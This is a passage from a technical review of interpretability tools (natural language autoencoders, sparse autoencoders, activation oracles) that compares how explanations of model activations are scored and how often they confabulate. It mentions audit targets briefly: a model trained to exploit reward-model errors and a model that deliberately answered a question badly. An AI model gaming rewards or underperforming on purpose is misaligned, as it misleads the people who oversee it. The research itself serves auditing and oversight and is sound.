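Lek and colleagues illustrate this with activations that point right, left, up or down, all equally likely. The text "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left cancel, so the average stays at zero. The same formula gives the other rows:

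| Text | Possible directions | Bits | Length of μ | Best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | all four | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "horizontal" | right, left | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "right or up" | right, up | 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "right" | right | 2 | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" are equally specific. One gets no credit and the other removes 70% of the error.

Real activations will rarely cancel exactly, but almost cancelling has much the same effect. If strong praise and strong criticism push an activation in opposite directions, the explanation "The writer feels strongly about this" is useful to a person but almost useless to the reconstructor, because it doesn't specify the direction.

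One remedy is to give the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the text, and to score the text by how much it helps remove the blur. If the blurred vector lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to rule out up. Lek and colleagues calculate that "horizontal" would score about 0.69 nats, which equals the one bit in the table. They based a training method, Flow-NLA, on this score, and it also limited the growth of false claims.

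### Copying the source

FVE can also overstate how detailed an explanation is, because quoting the last few words of the source is a good way to rebuild the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version of their NLA that reads 12 consecutive positions instead of one. Its explanations contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied exactly from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

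A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the source, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Copying those tokens would therefore achieve most of the NLA's score. A better statistic would be the share of the remaining variance that the NLA accounts for, which is (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 44%. This figure is still rough, because the variance the NLA explains may not include all the variance the 12 tokens explain.

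Copying also inflates the count of bits. A 12-token quotation may fit only one position in a corpus of a million positions, which gives it the full 19.9 bits, but a user who has the source learns nothing from it. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider copying a major problem so far, since the copying NLA did about as well as the ordinary one on most of their other tests. The 2.8 tokens that the ordinary NLA copies are also too few to account for much. But any comparison that relies on FVE should also report the score for copied text.

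### Telling similar texts apart

Contrast measures leave the activation out and ask what a reader can tell from the explanation. Lek and colleagues take two similar source texts and a question that has a different answer for each. In their example the texts are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. A language model answers from an explanation alone. It reads the explanation of the right text on one occasion and that of its near twin, the "hard negative", on another. With y as the correct answer for the right text, the hard-negative separation is

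separation = log [ p(y | matched explanation) / p(y | hard-negative explanation) ]

An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book fits both texts, so the two probabilities are equal and the separation is 0. If the explanations identify the lender, the model might assign "Alice" a probability of 80% in one case and 20% in the other, and the separation is log 4, or 1.39 nats.

Lek and colleagues built 658 such pairs from 12 datasets by finding texts with similar wording. They retrained NLAs on three open models. Separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within the first few hundred training steps. This increase is the most direct evidence so far that training adds detail a reader can use, beyond the general topic.

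The doubling overstates the improvement, though. Lek and colleagues split the separation into two parts by comparing each probability with the one the model gives when it has no explanation:

- The gain from the matched explanation rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats.
- The penalty from the hard negative rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats.

With no explanation, the model does no better than chance. If it assigns each answer a probability of 50%, the gain cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the penalty has no upper limit. Moving from 80% to 95% confidence raises the gain from 0.47 to 0.64 and the penalty from 0.92 to 2.30. The penalty is real, since an explanation of Bob's loan should point to Bob, but it mostly reflects confidence. On the same 50% assumption, the gains mean that the typical probability of the right answer rose from about 60–67% to 68–82%. This is a real improvement,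 but the model is still often wrong or unsure.

Both parts stopped rising after about 200 steps. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, too, reconstruction kept improving after scores on mathematics and on dating old books had begun to decline. A higher FVE late in training is therefore weak evidence of more useful detail.

The contrast method gives no credit for detail that the questions don't cover, and the score depends on how similar the paired texts are. Lek and colleagues' questions are also about the source text, which a user could read directly. The method's main advantage is that the reader needs only text, so the same test could be used on a list of feature labels without any changes.

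### Vagueness ratings and claim counts

One can also have a language model rate how vague an explanation is. Bazzani and Mossing did this with Claude Opus 4.8 while they trained NLAs to make fewer false claims. A short phase of this training at the end raised the average rating only from 3.2 to 3.6, where higher is vaguer. The text was much vaguer when they rewarded truth from the start. For example, when a source announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained for truth throughout wrote of a "likely university setting".

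A rating like this detects hedging and empty phrases, as a human editor would. But it has no unit, and it doesn't measure truth, since the explanation that names two wrong universities is the less vague one. It would also be unfair to feature lists, because broad labels can be specific in combination.

Counting claims has the opposite bias. In several studies, judges split an NLA explanation into separate claims and check each against the source. This method sensibly counts the 13 rabbits as one or two claims, but it counts a list of 250 active features as about 250 claims, whether or not they are informative. The count also depends on how judges split the explanation, since "a purge at the Korean court in 1519" could be one claim or three. And it omits claims about what the model is planning if nobody can check them, although these claims are often the reason for using the tool.

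Weighting each distinct claim by its specificity would solve part of the problem. Denamganaï defines a claim's informativeness, which is its specificity in bits, as −log of the share of activations it is true of. Denamganaï gives "the model is processing text" as an example of a claim with no information. Overlap between claims would still be a problem, as it is for any count in bits.

### A test for both kinds of explanation

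A fair test should depend only on what a reader can get from the text. Contrast is the best starting point, because it doesn't matter to the reader where the text came from. The test needs one model and one layer for which both tools exist. Gemma-3-27B is a reasonable candidate, with labelled SAE features and a public NLA, but the layers would have to match. (The NLA reads layer 41, and the SAE features that *SAEVerbalizer* checked by hand come from layer 31.)

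| Element | Feature list | Free-text explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader gets | Labels of the active features with strengths, strongest first | The explanation as the verbalizer wrote it |
| Length | Cut at 50, 150 and 500 tokens, plus the whole list | Cut at 50, 150 and 500 tokens |
| Reader | A language model that sees neither the source nor the activation | The same model |
| Reconstructor | A new one, trained on such lists | A new one of the same size, trained on such explanations |

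The pairs of source texts should have three levels of similarity: different subjects; the same subject but different events, such as two trials at the Joseon court; and the same words in different roles, as with Alice and Bob. The level at which the reader's accuracy drops to 50% shows how fine-grained the explanation is. The question writer should see only the source texts, so that the questions don't favor one tool's vocabulary.

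Both texts in a pair should end in the same 12 or more tokens, so that copying the ending doesn't help and a correct answer has to come from information the activation carries over from earlier in the text. Some differences between the texts won't be in the activations. A simple classifier trained on the activations can find many of the differences that are, and the test should keep only the ones it finds. This slightly favours SAEs, because a simple classifier finds the kind of information that an SAE's encoder can also detect.

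The main scores should be the share of correct answers and the gain from the matched explanation. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the share is at most 1.6 percentage points. A confident wrong answer lowers the gain sharply, which discourages invented detail. Explanations of unrelated activations would serve as the baseline. Some questions should also be about what the model did next, so that the answer isn't in the source. Lek and colleagues already ask whether the model went on to answer, refuse or request clarification.

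The round trip uses new reconstructors because a reconstructor trained together with a verbalizer can develop a private code with it. This happened in Dingeto's runs on synthetic data, where jointly trained reconstructors scored the verbalizer's text 0.17 to 0.38 higher than independent ones did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their NLAs, so the new reconstructors are a precaution. Whether or not there is a private code, each new reconstructor should receive the last 12 source tokens, once with the explanation and once without, and only the difference between the two scores should count.

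Scoring explanations at several lengths matters because the tools spread their detail differently. At 500 tokens, a list has room for perhaps 30 or 40 of its few hundred labels. If the list's score keeps rising as labels are added and the full list outscores the free text, the list contains finer detail, but few people will read all of it.

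## Whether the specific claims in an explanation are true

In the NLAs researchers have checked, most claims that name a person or title, or give a quotation, are false or unsupported by the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation a key limitation of their method, and two later studies of smaller, open models found higher rates. The harm depends on whether the reader expects confabulation and whether a claim that is false about the text must also be false about the activation.

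### Themes, entities and details

The developers ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, including one about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims that one can check against the document, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged whether the document supported each one. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the results as percentages:

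| Kind of claim | Example | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

The large drop in accuracy is between claims about themes and claims about named entities. Claims that name an entity are hardly more reliable than alleged quotations (28% versus 24%), and Haiku's occasional sorting mistakes could account for that difference. The false claims were usually related to the document, such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty.

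A reader without the document can still partly judge which claims are true by checking which ones recur. The developers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that came up repeatedly were more likely to be true. We would expect this if the verbalizer fills gaps with random guesses, since the same wrong king is unlikely to come up ten times. But if it tends to name one famous king whenever a text is about Korea, that error will recur too.

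The reconstruction error is a weaker signal of whether a claim is true. When the developers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns held on average but were noisy on individual texts. This is consistent with Dingeto and Denamganaï's finding that editing a single claim made little difference to the reconstruction.

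If true claims help the reconstructor more, reinforcement learning should remove the false ones. It does remove useless text. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* added one sentence to every summary in the warm start: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 iterations. The sentence was the same in every summary, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up part of the 150-token limit. An invented Korean king is harder to remove, presumably because he appears mainly in explanations of texts about Korea and so still helps the reconstructor find roughly the right activation.

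Training may also do little to make most of an explanation accurate. The same post cites earlier work on the typical three-paragraph explanation, in which the last paragraph describes the final token. Deleting that paragraph made the reconstruction much worse, while deleting the other two barely affected it. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full version. The verbalizer can therefore make up many details about people and events with little effect on the reconstruction, as long as it describes the end of the text well.

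### Error rates in the released NLAs

Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into separate claims and labeled each claim as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or neither. For the first two labels, it had to quote the source. Assertion risk is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported, which equals 1 minus precision if the source text is the standard of truth. The researchers also measured how many of an explanation's tokens belong to such claims.

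| NLA for | Assertion risk | Tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One source in the study is a single sentence that gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name. An NLA for Qwen produced an explanation with the right theme, a person's real name, but all three names it gave were wrong: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames look a little like "Grizzell", so the activation may have encoded something about the spelling.

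These rates may be worse than a user would see on long documents. Lek and colleagues took their sources from 12 classification datasets, and a source as short as the one about Jonn Hart can't support any claim about what came earlier in the text. NLAs are trained on longer documents, so they may describe an earlier passage even when there is none. The explanations still contained enough correct information for a language model given only the explanation to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

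### Whether training adds false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level while their NLAs trained. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and report that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Their main chart plots an index, which starts at 1:

index = ½ × (assertion risk now / at the start + writing defects now / at the start)

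The index correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model. But writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and repetition, rose much faster than assertion risk. They increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation and ended between 1.38 and 1.63, so they at least nearly doubled. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 points, or about a sixth, from an already high level. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from worse writing. The two teams agree on this decline, since the Claude NLAs also wrote worse as training went on.

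The figures still differ by up to 11 points, and *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* supports the higher one. In its NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims judged true fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training, even though the judge was instructed to give partial credit generously.

Differences in measurement could explain some of this disagreement. The Claude study counted only verifiably false claims, whereas Lek and colleagues also counted claims the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two categories overlap heavily, though, since "the text mentions King Jungjong" is verifiably false if he isn't in the text. Model size is a more likely explanation. The studies that found a rise used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and among the released NLAs the two smallest models also have the highest error rates. To settle this, someone would have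 to use the same judge to evaluate a large and a small model at several stages of training. None of the studies found that reinforcement learning makes a normally initialized NLA more truthful.

### False about the text, or false about the activation

All these rates compare the explanation with the source text, but an explanation is supposed to describe the activation. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, the hidden state, and the model's whole process, such as planning. Only truths about the input can be checked without access to information hidden inside the model. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* uses "plausible" instead of "true" for the same reason.

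The explanation of the carrot couplet presents "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, which is false, since the line ends in "grab it". To test whether the activation nevertheless contained information about a rabbit, the developers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked cleanly only about half the time, but it is reasonable evidence that a claim can be wrong about the text and still accurately reflect the model's plan for the next line. The judge used by Lek and colleagues leaves out predictions and claims about hidden computation, so it wouldn't penalize "a rabbit probably comes next", but it would count the same information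 as an error if the verbalizer wrote it as a quotation.

Most invented details are probably not of this kind. Dingeto trained probes on the Qwen activations and scored them on a scale from 0% (chance) to 100% (perfect). The probes scored only about 6% at recovering specific facts from the text, compared with 18% for its general meaning. If a fact isn't in the activation, the verbalizer can only guess it. Dingeto also tested NLAs on artificial stories, where every fact was known in advance. The NLAs made claims about facts the model hadn't read yet, and although they stated these claims with full confidence, they were right no more often than chance. Even the claims that happened to be true can't have been read from the activation.

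An explanation's error rate could be lower when checked against the activation than against the text, because the activation may contain plans and associations that the text does not. It could also be higher, because a lucky guess may be true of the text but not reflect anything in the activation. The probe results suggest that the two rates are close for names and quotations. For claims about what the model expects or suspects, the rate measured on the text is a poor guide to the rate for the activation and could be too high or too low.

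### What an unreliable detail is worth

A detail that is usually wrong can still be informative, provided the reader knows how often it is wrong. Let q be the share of all positions at which a claim is true, and p the share of the claim's appearances in explanations that are correct. Before reading the explanation, the reader should give the claim a probability of q, and afterwards p. The average gain in bits is

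p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The left term is the reader's gain when the claim is true, and the right term is the reader's loss when it is false. If the claim is always true, p is 1 and the formula reduces to log₂(1/q), the specificity in bits.

The table applies this to two claims from the invented corpus: that the text concerns East Asian history, and that it is in the middle of naming the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. The top two rows use invented truth rates, and the bottom two use the measured rates for themes and details in the Opus 4.6 NLA:

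| Claim | Base rate q | Truth rate p | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian history | 0.02 | 0.90 | 4.6 bits |
| Naming the Annals | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 2.4 bits |
| East Asian history | 0.02 | 0.64 | 2.7 bits |
| Naming the Annals | 0.00002 | 0.24 | 3.0 bits |

At the measured rates, the detail carries slightly more information than the theme. Because the detail is a thousand times rarer, it can be wrong three times out of four and still carry as much information. If the theme were right nine times in ten, the detail would have to be right about 36% of the time to match it. At a truth rate of 5%, which is closer to what the small Qwen NLAs achieve, the detail carries only half a bit.

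The formula also undervalues wrong details that are nearly right. Suppose that when an explanation mentions the Annals, it is correct 20% of the time, and another 70% of the time the text is at least about East Asian history. The reader's probabilities for "the Annals", "East Asian history but not the Annals" and "something else" then go from 0.00002, 0.01998 and 0.98 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The gain is

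0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.00002) + 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.01998) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.98) = 5.9 bits

An explanation that mentioned only East Asian history and was right 90% of the time would give 4.6 bits. A reader who treats the specific guess as a guess therefore gets more information from it than from the safe statement.

A trusting reader, who is 95% sure of a detail that is right 20% of the time, does much worse. This reader gains 15.5 bits when the detail is right and loses 4.3 when it is wrong. The average is 0.2 × 15.5 − 0.8 × 4.3, or about −0.3 bits, so on this question the reader would be better off without the explanation. Knowing the error rate matters about as much as the error rate itself, and an NLA's output doesn't include it.

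### Rewarding the verbalizer for truth

Rewarding a verbalizer only for true claims encourages vagueness, even though it is the obvious way to reduce false ones. Denamganaï points out that if a statement is true of a state, so is every weaker statement that follows from it. A verbalizer can therefore avoid all errors by writing almost nothing of substance.

Bazzani and Mossing ran into this problem when they penalized false claims throughout training. One source text is a short blurb for a mix by new artists, with the tags "indie, folk, psychedelic". The ordinary NLA described a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC" that promotes vinyl playlists. The printed excerpt doesn't mention Washington or vinyl. The NLA with the truth reward described a "music listing involving release or artist context", which is unlikely to be false but would fit many other music pages. A reader who knows to ignore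 the city learns more from the ordinary NLA's description.

Their second attempt was much more successful. They trained the NLAs normally for 500 iterations and added the truth reward only for a final 50. Claude Opus 4.8 read the document up to the activation, together with four sampled continuations, and gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. Training then added

0.0213 · (s − 5)/4

to the reconstruction reward, a weight chosen so that the score would account for about half of the variation in the total. The continuations allowed the judge to give credit for correct expectations as well as correct descriptions, and its instructions gave almost no credit for statements that are true but empty.

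Bazzani and Mossing report that checkable claims became substantially more accurate, while the explanations became only slightly vaguer. Opus 4.8 also graded the accuracy test, so some of the improvement may come from learning that judge's preferences.

The one clear loss was that, after the final phase, the NLAs less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had injected into the model's activations. A likely reason is that the injected concept isn't in the text, so a judge who sees only the text can't reward a mention of it. The final phase may have shifted the verbalizer's descriptions toward what fits the document and away from what is in the activation. For anyone using an NLA to look for thoughts that the text doesn't show, this is a bigger concern than the vagueness.

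### Changing what reconstruction rewards

Flow-NLA, which rewards text for helping to clean up a blurred activation, doesn't check claims against the source at all. Lek and colleagues compared it with standard NLAs that they had trained on the same models:

| Model and method | Assertion risk | Tokens in such claims | Questions about the text | Model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 83.7% | 68.3% | 79.7% | 74.9% |
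| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 80.3% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 77.8% | 44.2% | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 81.3% | 41.5% | 77.5% | 73.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 78.4% | 69.6% |

The last two columns measure how well a reader can use an explanation alone to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and to tell whether the model went on to answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Assertion risk fell by 8.5 to 17 points, and answers about the text were as good as before. The results on the model's behaviour are mixed, but they come from only 248 conversations, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

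Flow-NLA could have reduced unsupported claims by making its explanations vaguer, and Lek and colleagues didn't rate vagueness. Their contrast test with similar texts suggests that the explanations lost little detail. Late in training, the scores for Apertus were the same under both methods, and for Qwen and Gemma the only difference was a slightly lower penalty for a mismatched explanation under Flow-NLA. The improvement is real but modest, since between 61% and 73% of the claims still lack support. Some of it may not be due to the new reward, because the Flow-NLA runs also scored explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's recent versions, which the standard recipe doesn't do.

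Dingeto tried a different reward, for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but an independent count of such claims didn't change. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a unit.

### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto argues that the model under study has to change, because a better reader can't report facts that aren't in the activation. The resulting method, RECAP, has four steps:

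1. Choose the facts that should stay readable, such as which of 64 content words occur in the recent text.
2. Attach linear classifiers to one layer, which predict those facts from the activation.
3. Train the model and the classifiers together on the usual language-modelling loss plus a weighted classifier loss.
4. Set the classifiers aside, and train a new probe and a new NLA on the model's activations.

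On Pythia-160M, a very small open model, 44% to 46% of the NLA's claims that a word was present were correct when the model had been trained with RECAP, compared with 6% when it had not. If the 1.5% base rate that Dingeto gives is the chance that a given word is present, each claim provides about 1.7 bits of information with RECAP and less than 0.1 without it. The NLA also identified 29% of the words that were present with RECAP, compared with 7% without it.

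A new probe did better still, with about 80% of the words it reported being correct at the NLA's level of recall. Dingeto therefore recommends generating claims with the verbalizer and checking them with the probe. The probe flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. When an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

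RECAP's main weakness is that someone has to choose the facts in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe was no better than on an ordinary model. Using 64 words had no clear effect on the model's language skills, but using 512 made them noticeably worse. The method also requires further training of the model, and later fine-tuning without the classifiers removes the effect within a few hundred steps. RECAP is therefore good for checking claims that an auditor expects, but free text is attractive mainly because it can contain claims nobody expected.

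### How feature lists go wrong

A sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to add made-up details, because its encoder is a simple calculation with no stored facts to fill gaps with. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can infer things the activation doesn't encode. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that linear tools presumably hallucinate less, though they didn't measure this.

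But a feature's strength makes a claim only when combined with its label, and labels are often wrong. For example, a feature might respond to royal successions in any country but be labelled "Korean history and culture" because the labeller's examples happened to be Korean. The list for a text about a Habsburg succession would then show that label with a high strength, and the same error would recur for other dynasties outside Korea. An NLA might name the wrong emperor for one Habsburg text and the right one for the next.

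This difference determines which checks work:

| Check | Wrong feature label | Invented claim in an NLA explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool again on the same activation | No help, the result is identical | Some help, the wording and the guesses vary |
| Compare neighbouring tokens | Little help, the label can repeat with the feature | Some help, true claims recur more often |
| Look at other texts | Reveals the error, and one correction fixes every text | Says little about this claim |

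Recurrence is the main rule of thumb for reading NLA explanations, but it doesn't work for feature lists, because a mislabeled feature that is active on ten tokens in a row shows the same wrong label ten times.

Activation oracles can also build a false answer from the question they are given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, in which the model had deliberately answered badly. The oracle's answer was that users choose the string "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which is unrelated to the case. The researchers found such errors harder to recognize than those of an NLA because the invented answer can fit the user's question.

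None of these studies measured errors in feature labels and free-text explanations on the same documents. Researchers could do this with the judge that Lek and colleagues used, by treating each active feature's label as a claim about the source. Broad labels would have an advantage in such a test, as themes do in NLA explanations, so researchers would have to report how many bits of information the claims carry as well as how many are true.

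## What each kind of explanation leaves out

An explanation with no false claims can still omit most of what an activation encodes. For an SAE, researchers can measure part of the omission by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. The difference is the SAE's error, which none of the feature labels describe. The error accounted for up to 35% of the activation variance in the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024. It accounted for 15% in the best SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which was trained on a much smaller model.

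### The error of a sparse autoencoder

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) is the main study of what this error contains, and no later study seems to have repeated its measurements. It used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, Engels et al. fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error. This divides the error into a part the map can predict and a part it can't.

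If the model represents something along a direction for which the SAE has no feature, a linear map can still find it. The part of the SAE's error that a linear map can predict may therefore contain features that a better SAE could learn. This part made up about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE.

The unpredictable part is the more serious omission. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew when the number of active features was fixed, so bigger dictionaries reduced the error only by learning more of the predictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well, and its features were harder to interpret. They also found that both parts affected the model's next-token predictions in proportion to their size.

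Larger SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a longer or more finely divided list of features still leaves out a lot at those tokens. Anyone who shows users a feature list could print the size of the error next to it, since calculating it takes only a subtraction.

Engels and colleagues tried to shrink the unpredictable part in two ways. Searching for better feature strengths at run time hardly helped. Adding a linear prediction from the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the model helped more, which suggests that some of what an SAE misses at one layer is easier to find at another.

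### Concepts too rare for a feature

An SAE can also lack a feature for something the model has clearly learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest SAE, which had 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They also looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept has its own feature depends predictably on how often it occurs in the data, with rarer concepts needing a larger dictionary.

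Fewer than 300 of the SAE's 34 million features were active at a time, so the average feature was active at fewer than one position in 113,000. A feature for a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would hardly lower the average error, so training only weakly favors learning it.

Extra slots alone don't solve this, because the SAE also has to learn rare features from very few examples. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that for a feature active with probability ρ, the average training signal to its direction is proportional to ρ. A feature active at one token in a million therefore gets a ten-thousandth of the signal of one active at one token in a hundred. This may partly explain why the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test recovered almost only common features, even though their dictionaries were the right size. The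 natural-gradient paper proposes a training rule that divides out the factor ρ. It tests the rule on synthetic data with 16,384 true features, using an SAE with 16,384 slots so that a lack of slots can't explain any missing features.

A concept without its own feature may still appear in the list through broader features. For example, the SAE may represent a London borough with features for London, local government and place names. There are 32 boroughs, so a reader who learns only that the text concerns one of them loses up to 5 bits of information about which one. But the nearest feature can be misleading. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features for bird photographs with attributes labelled by people. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and none of the four pictures retrieved for that attribute showed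 any.

The omission matters most when the user is looking for the rare concept. In an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, the SAE had features for a model's individual quirks but none for the idea that connected them.

### The unread end of the list

Readers see even less than the SAE finds, because they usually look only at the strongest features. The annals sentence from the first section had seven labelled features, with strengths from 9.2 down to 1.9, and about 200 weaker ones. If the weaker ones each have a strength of 0.5 and all the directions are perpendicular, the seven strongest account for 77% of the squared length of the sum. But they make up only 23% of the total strength and 3% of the features.

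Sorting by strength helps users see what the text is mainly about, but it is a poor way to find a weak sign of suspicion that the text is a test, which could be anywhere among the 200. Users will probably miss it unless they know what to look for, in which case they can search the whole list as easily as the top seven.

### What the missing variance says about an NLA

An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, but its text doesn't necessarily omit 30% of the information. The text may include details that the reconstructor couldn't turn into the right direction. The reconstructor can also raise the FVE by inferring properties that the text leaves out. For example, if the text mentions only a trial at the Joseon court, the reconstructor can infer that the original passage is probably formal.

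A lower FVE doesn't always mean a less useful explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested whether a reader could recover known facts from the explanations. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much to draw precise conclusions about FVE from this comparison, since a more capable model may have activations that are easier to describe and harder to rebuild.

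On the test that improved least for Opus, a classification task, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may not contain the missing information, that the test may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words. The explanation leaves out something it should contain only in the last case, and we can't tell from FVE which case applies.

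### What longer training drops

Bazzani and Mossing provide the clearest evidence that an NLA can lose useful information while its reconstructions get better. They followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, with three seeds for each of four designs. Two of their tests matter most here:

- For historical period, the NLA described activations from four places in a prose excerpt written between 1700 and 1920. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to tell from the descriptions which of three eras the excerpt came from.
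- For mathematical reasoning, Qwen had to answer problems from the MATH benchmark immediately, without writing out any steps. The NLA described the activation just before the answer, and the judge checked whether any of five descriptions mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula.

Both scores rose steeply over the first 100 iterations, then declined up to iteration 500, even as the reconstruction reward kept improving. The information must have been in the activations, because the NLA's output had included it earlier in training.

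Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information contributes too little to reconstruction. Their explanations had a limit of 150 tokens, so a phrase about Vieta's formula takes up room the verbalizer could use for another guess at the next words, which may lower the error more. Poorer writing late in training could also have made the descriptions harder to judge, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores for finding a secret word, based on the same judge's reading of the same kind of text, kept improving for most of training.

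In one test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after a misleading hint, and the judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the hint had caused the mistake. Scores on this test, and on guessing the age of a blog's author, stopped improving after the first 100 iterations, and none of the new designs raised them. The activations may contain little information about the hint's effect or the author's age, in which case a longer or more detailed explanation wouldn't help. Whether the hint caused the mistake, for example, depends on what Qwen would have answered without it, which Qwen had no need to compute.

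### Readouts that appear at one layer and vanish at another

A model's calculation can pass through several steps across its layers, and a tool that reads one layer can show only what is present there. Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The researchers looked for the intermediate results at the last token, using a method that lists the words an activation inclines the model to say. About 70% of the way through the layers, 21 reached the top of the list. It was replaced by 42 about 8% further on, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. An explanation of a single layer could be correct and still mention only one of the three numbers.

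The auditing experiments of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show the same effect with a more abstract idea. The experiments used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the known errors of reward models, which grade answers during training. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models and their biases. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The later activations seem to encode the planned behavior but not the reason for it. Earlier work on SAE features also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers, so the difference is probably in the activations rather than in the NLAs.

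An obvious remedy is to read more layers at once. Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one token, but still used the reconstructor to rebuild only layer 24. This multilayer NLA recovered more of the six secret words that the ordinary NLA had found more easily in early layers. It was also better at detecting concepts that the researchers had added at layer 12, and it roughly matched or beat the ordinary NLA on the other tests.

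But giving the verbalizer more input doesn't make it report everything in that input. Training rewards mentioning a fact visible only at layer 12 only if doing so helps rebuild layer 24. The researchers tried to fix this by requiring the reconstructor to rebuild layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, but found no clear benefit. With the text limited to 150 tokens, requiring more layers may mainly have given the verbalizer more information to fit into the same space.

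### Information at one token or over many

The same problem arises along the text. An explanation of the last token can miss something that the model represented only ten tokens earlier. Bazzani and Mossing's attention-pooling NLA addresses this with a learned summary of the earlier positions. It compares the current activation with each earlier one and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. The verbalizer then receives, along with the 28 layers, the weighted sum

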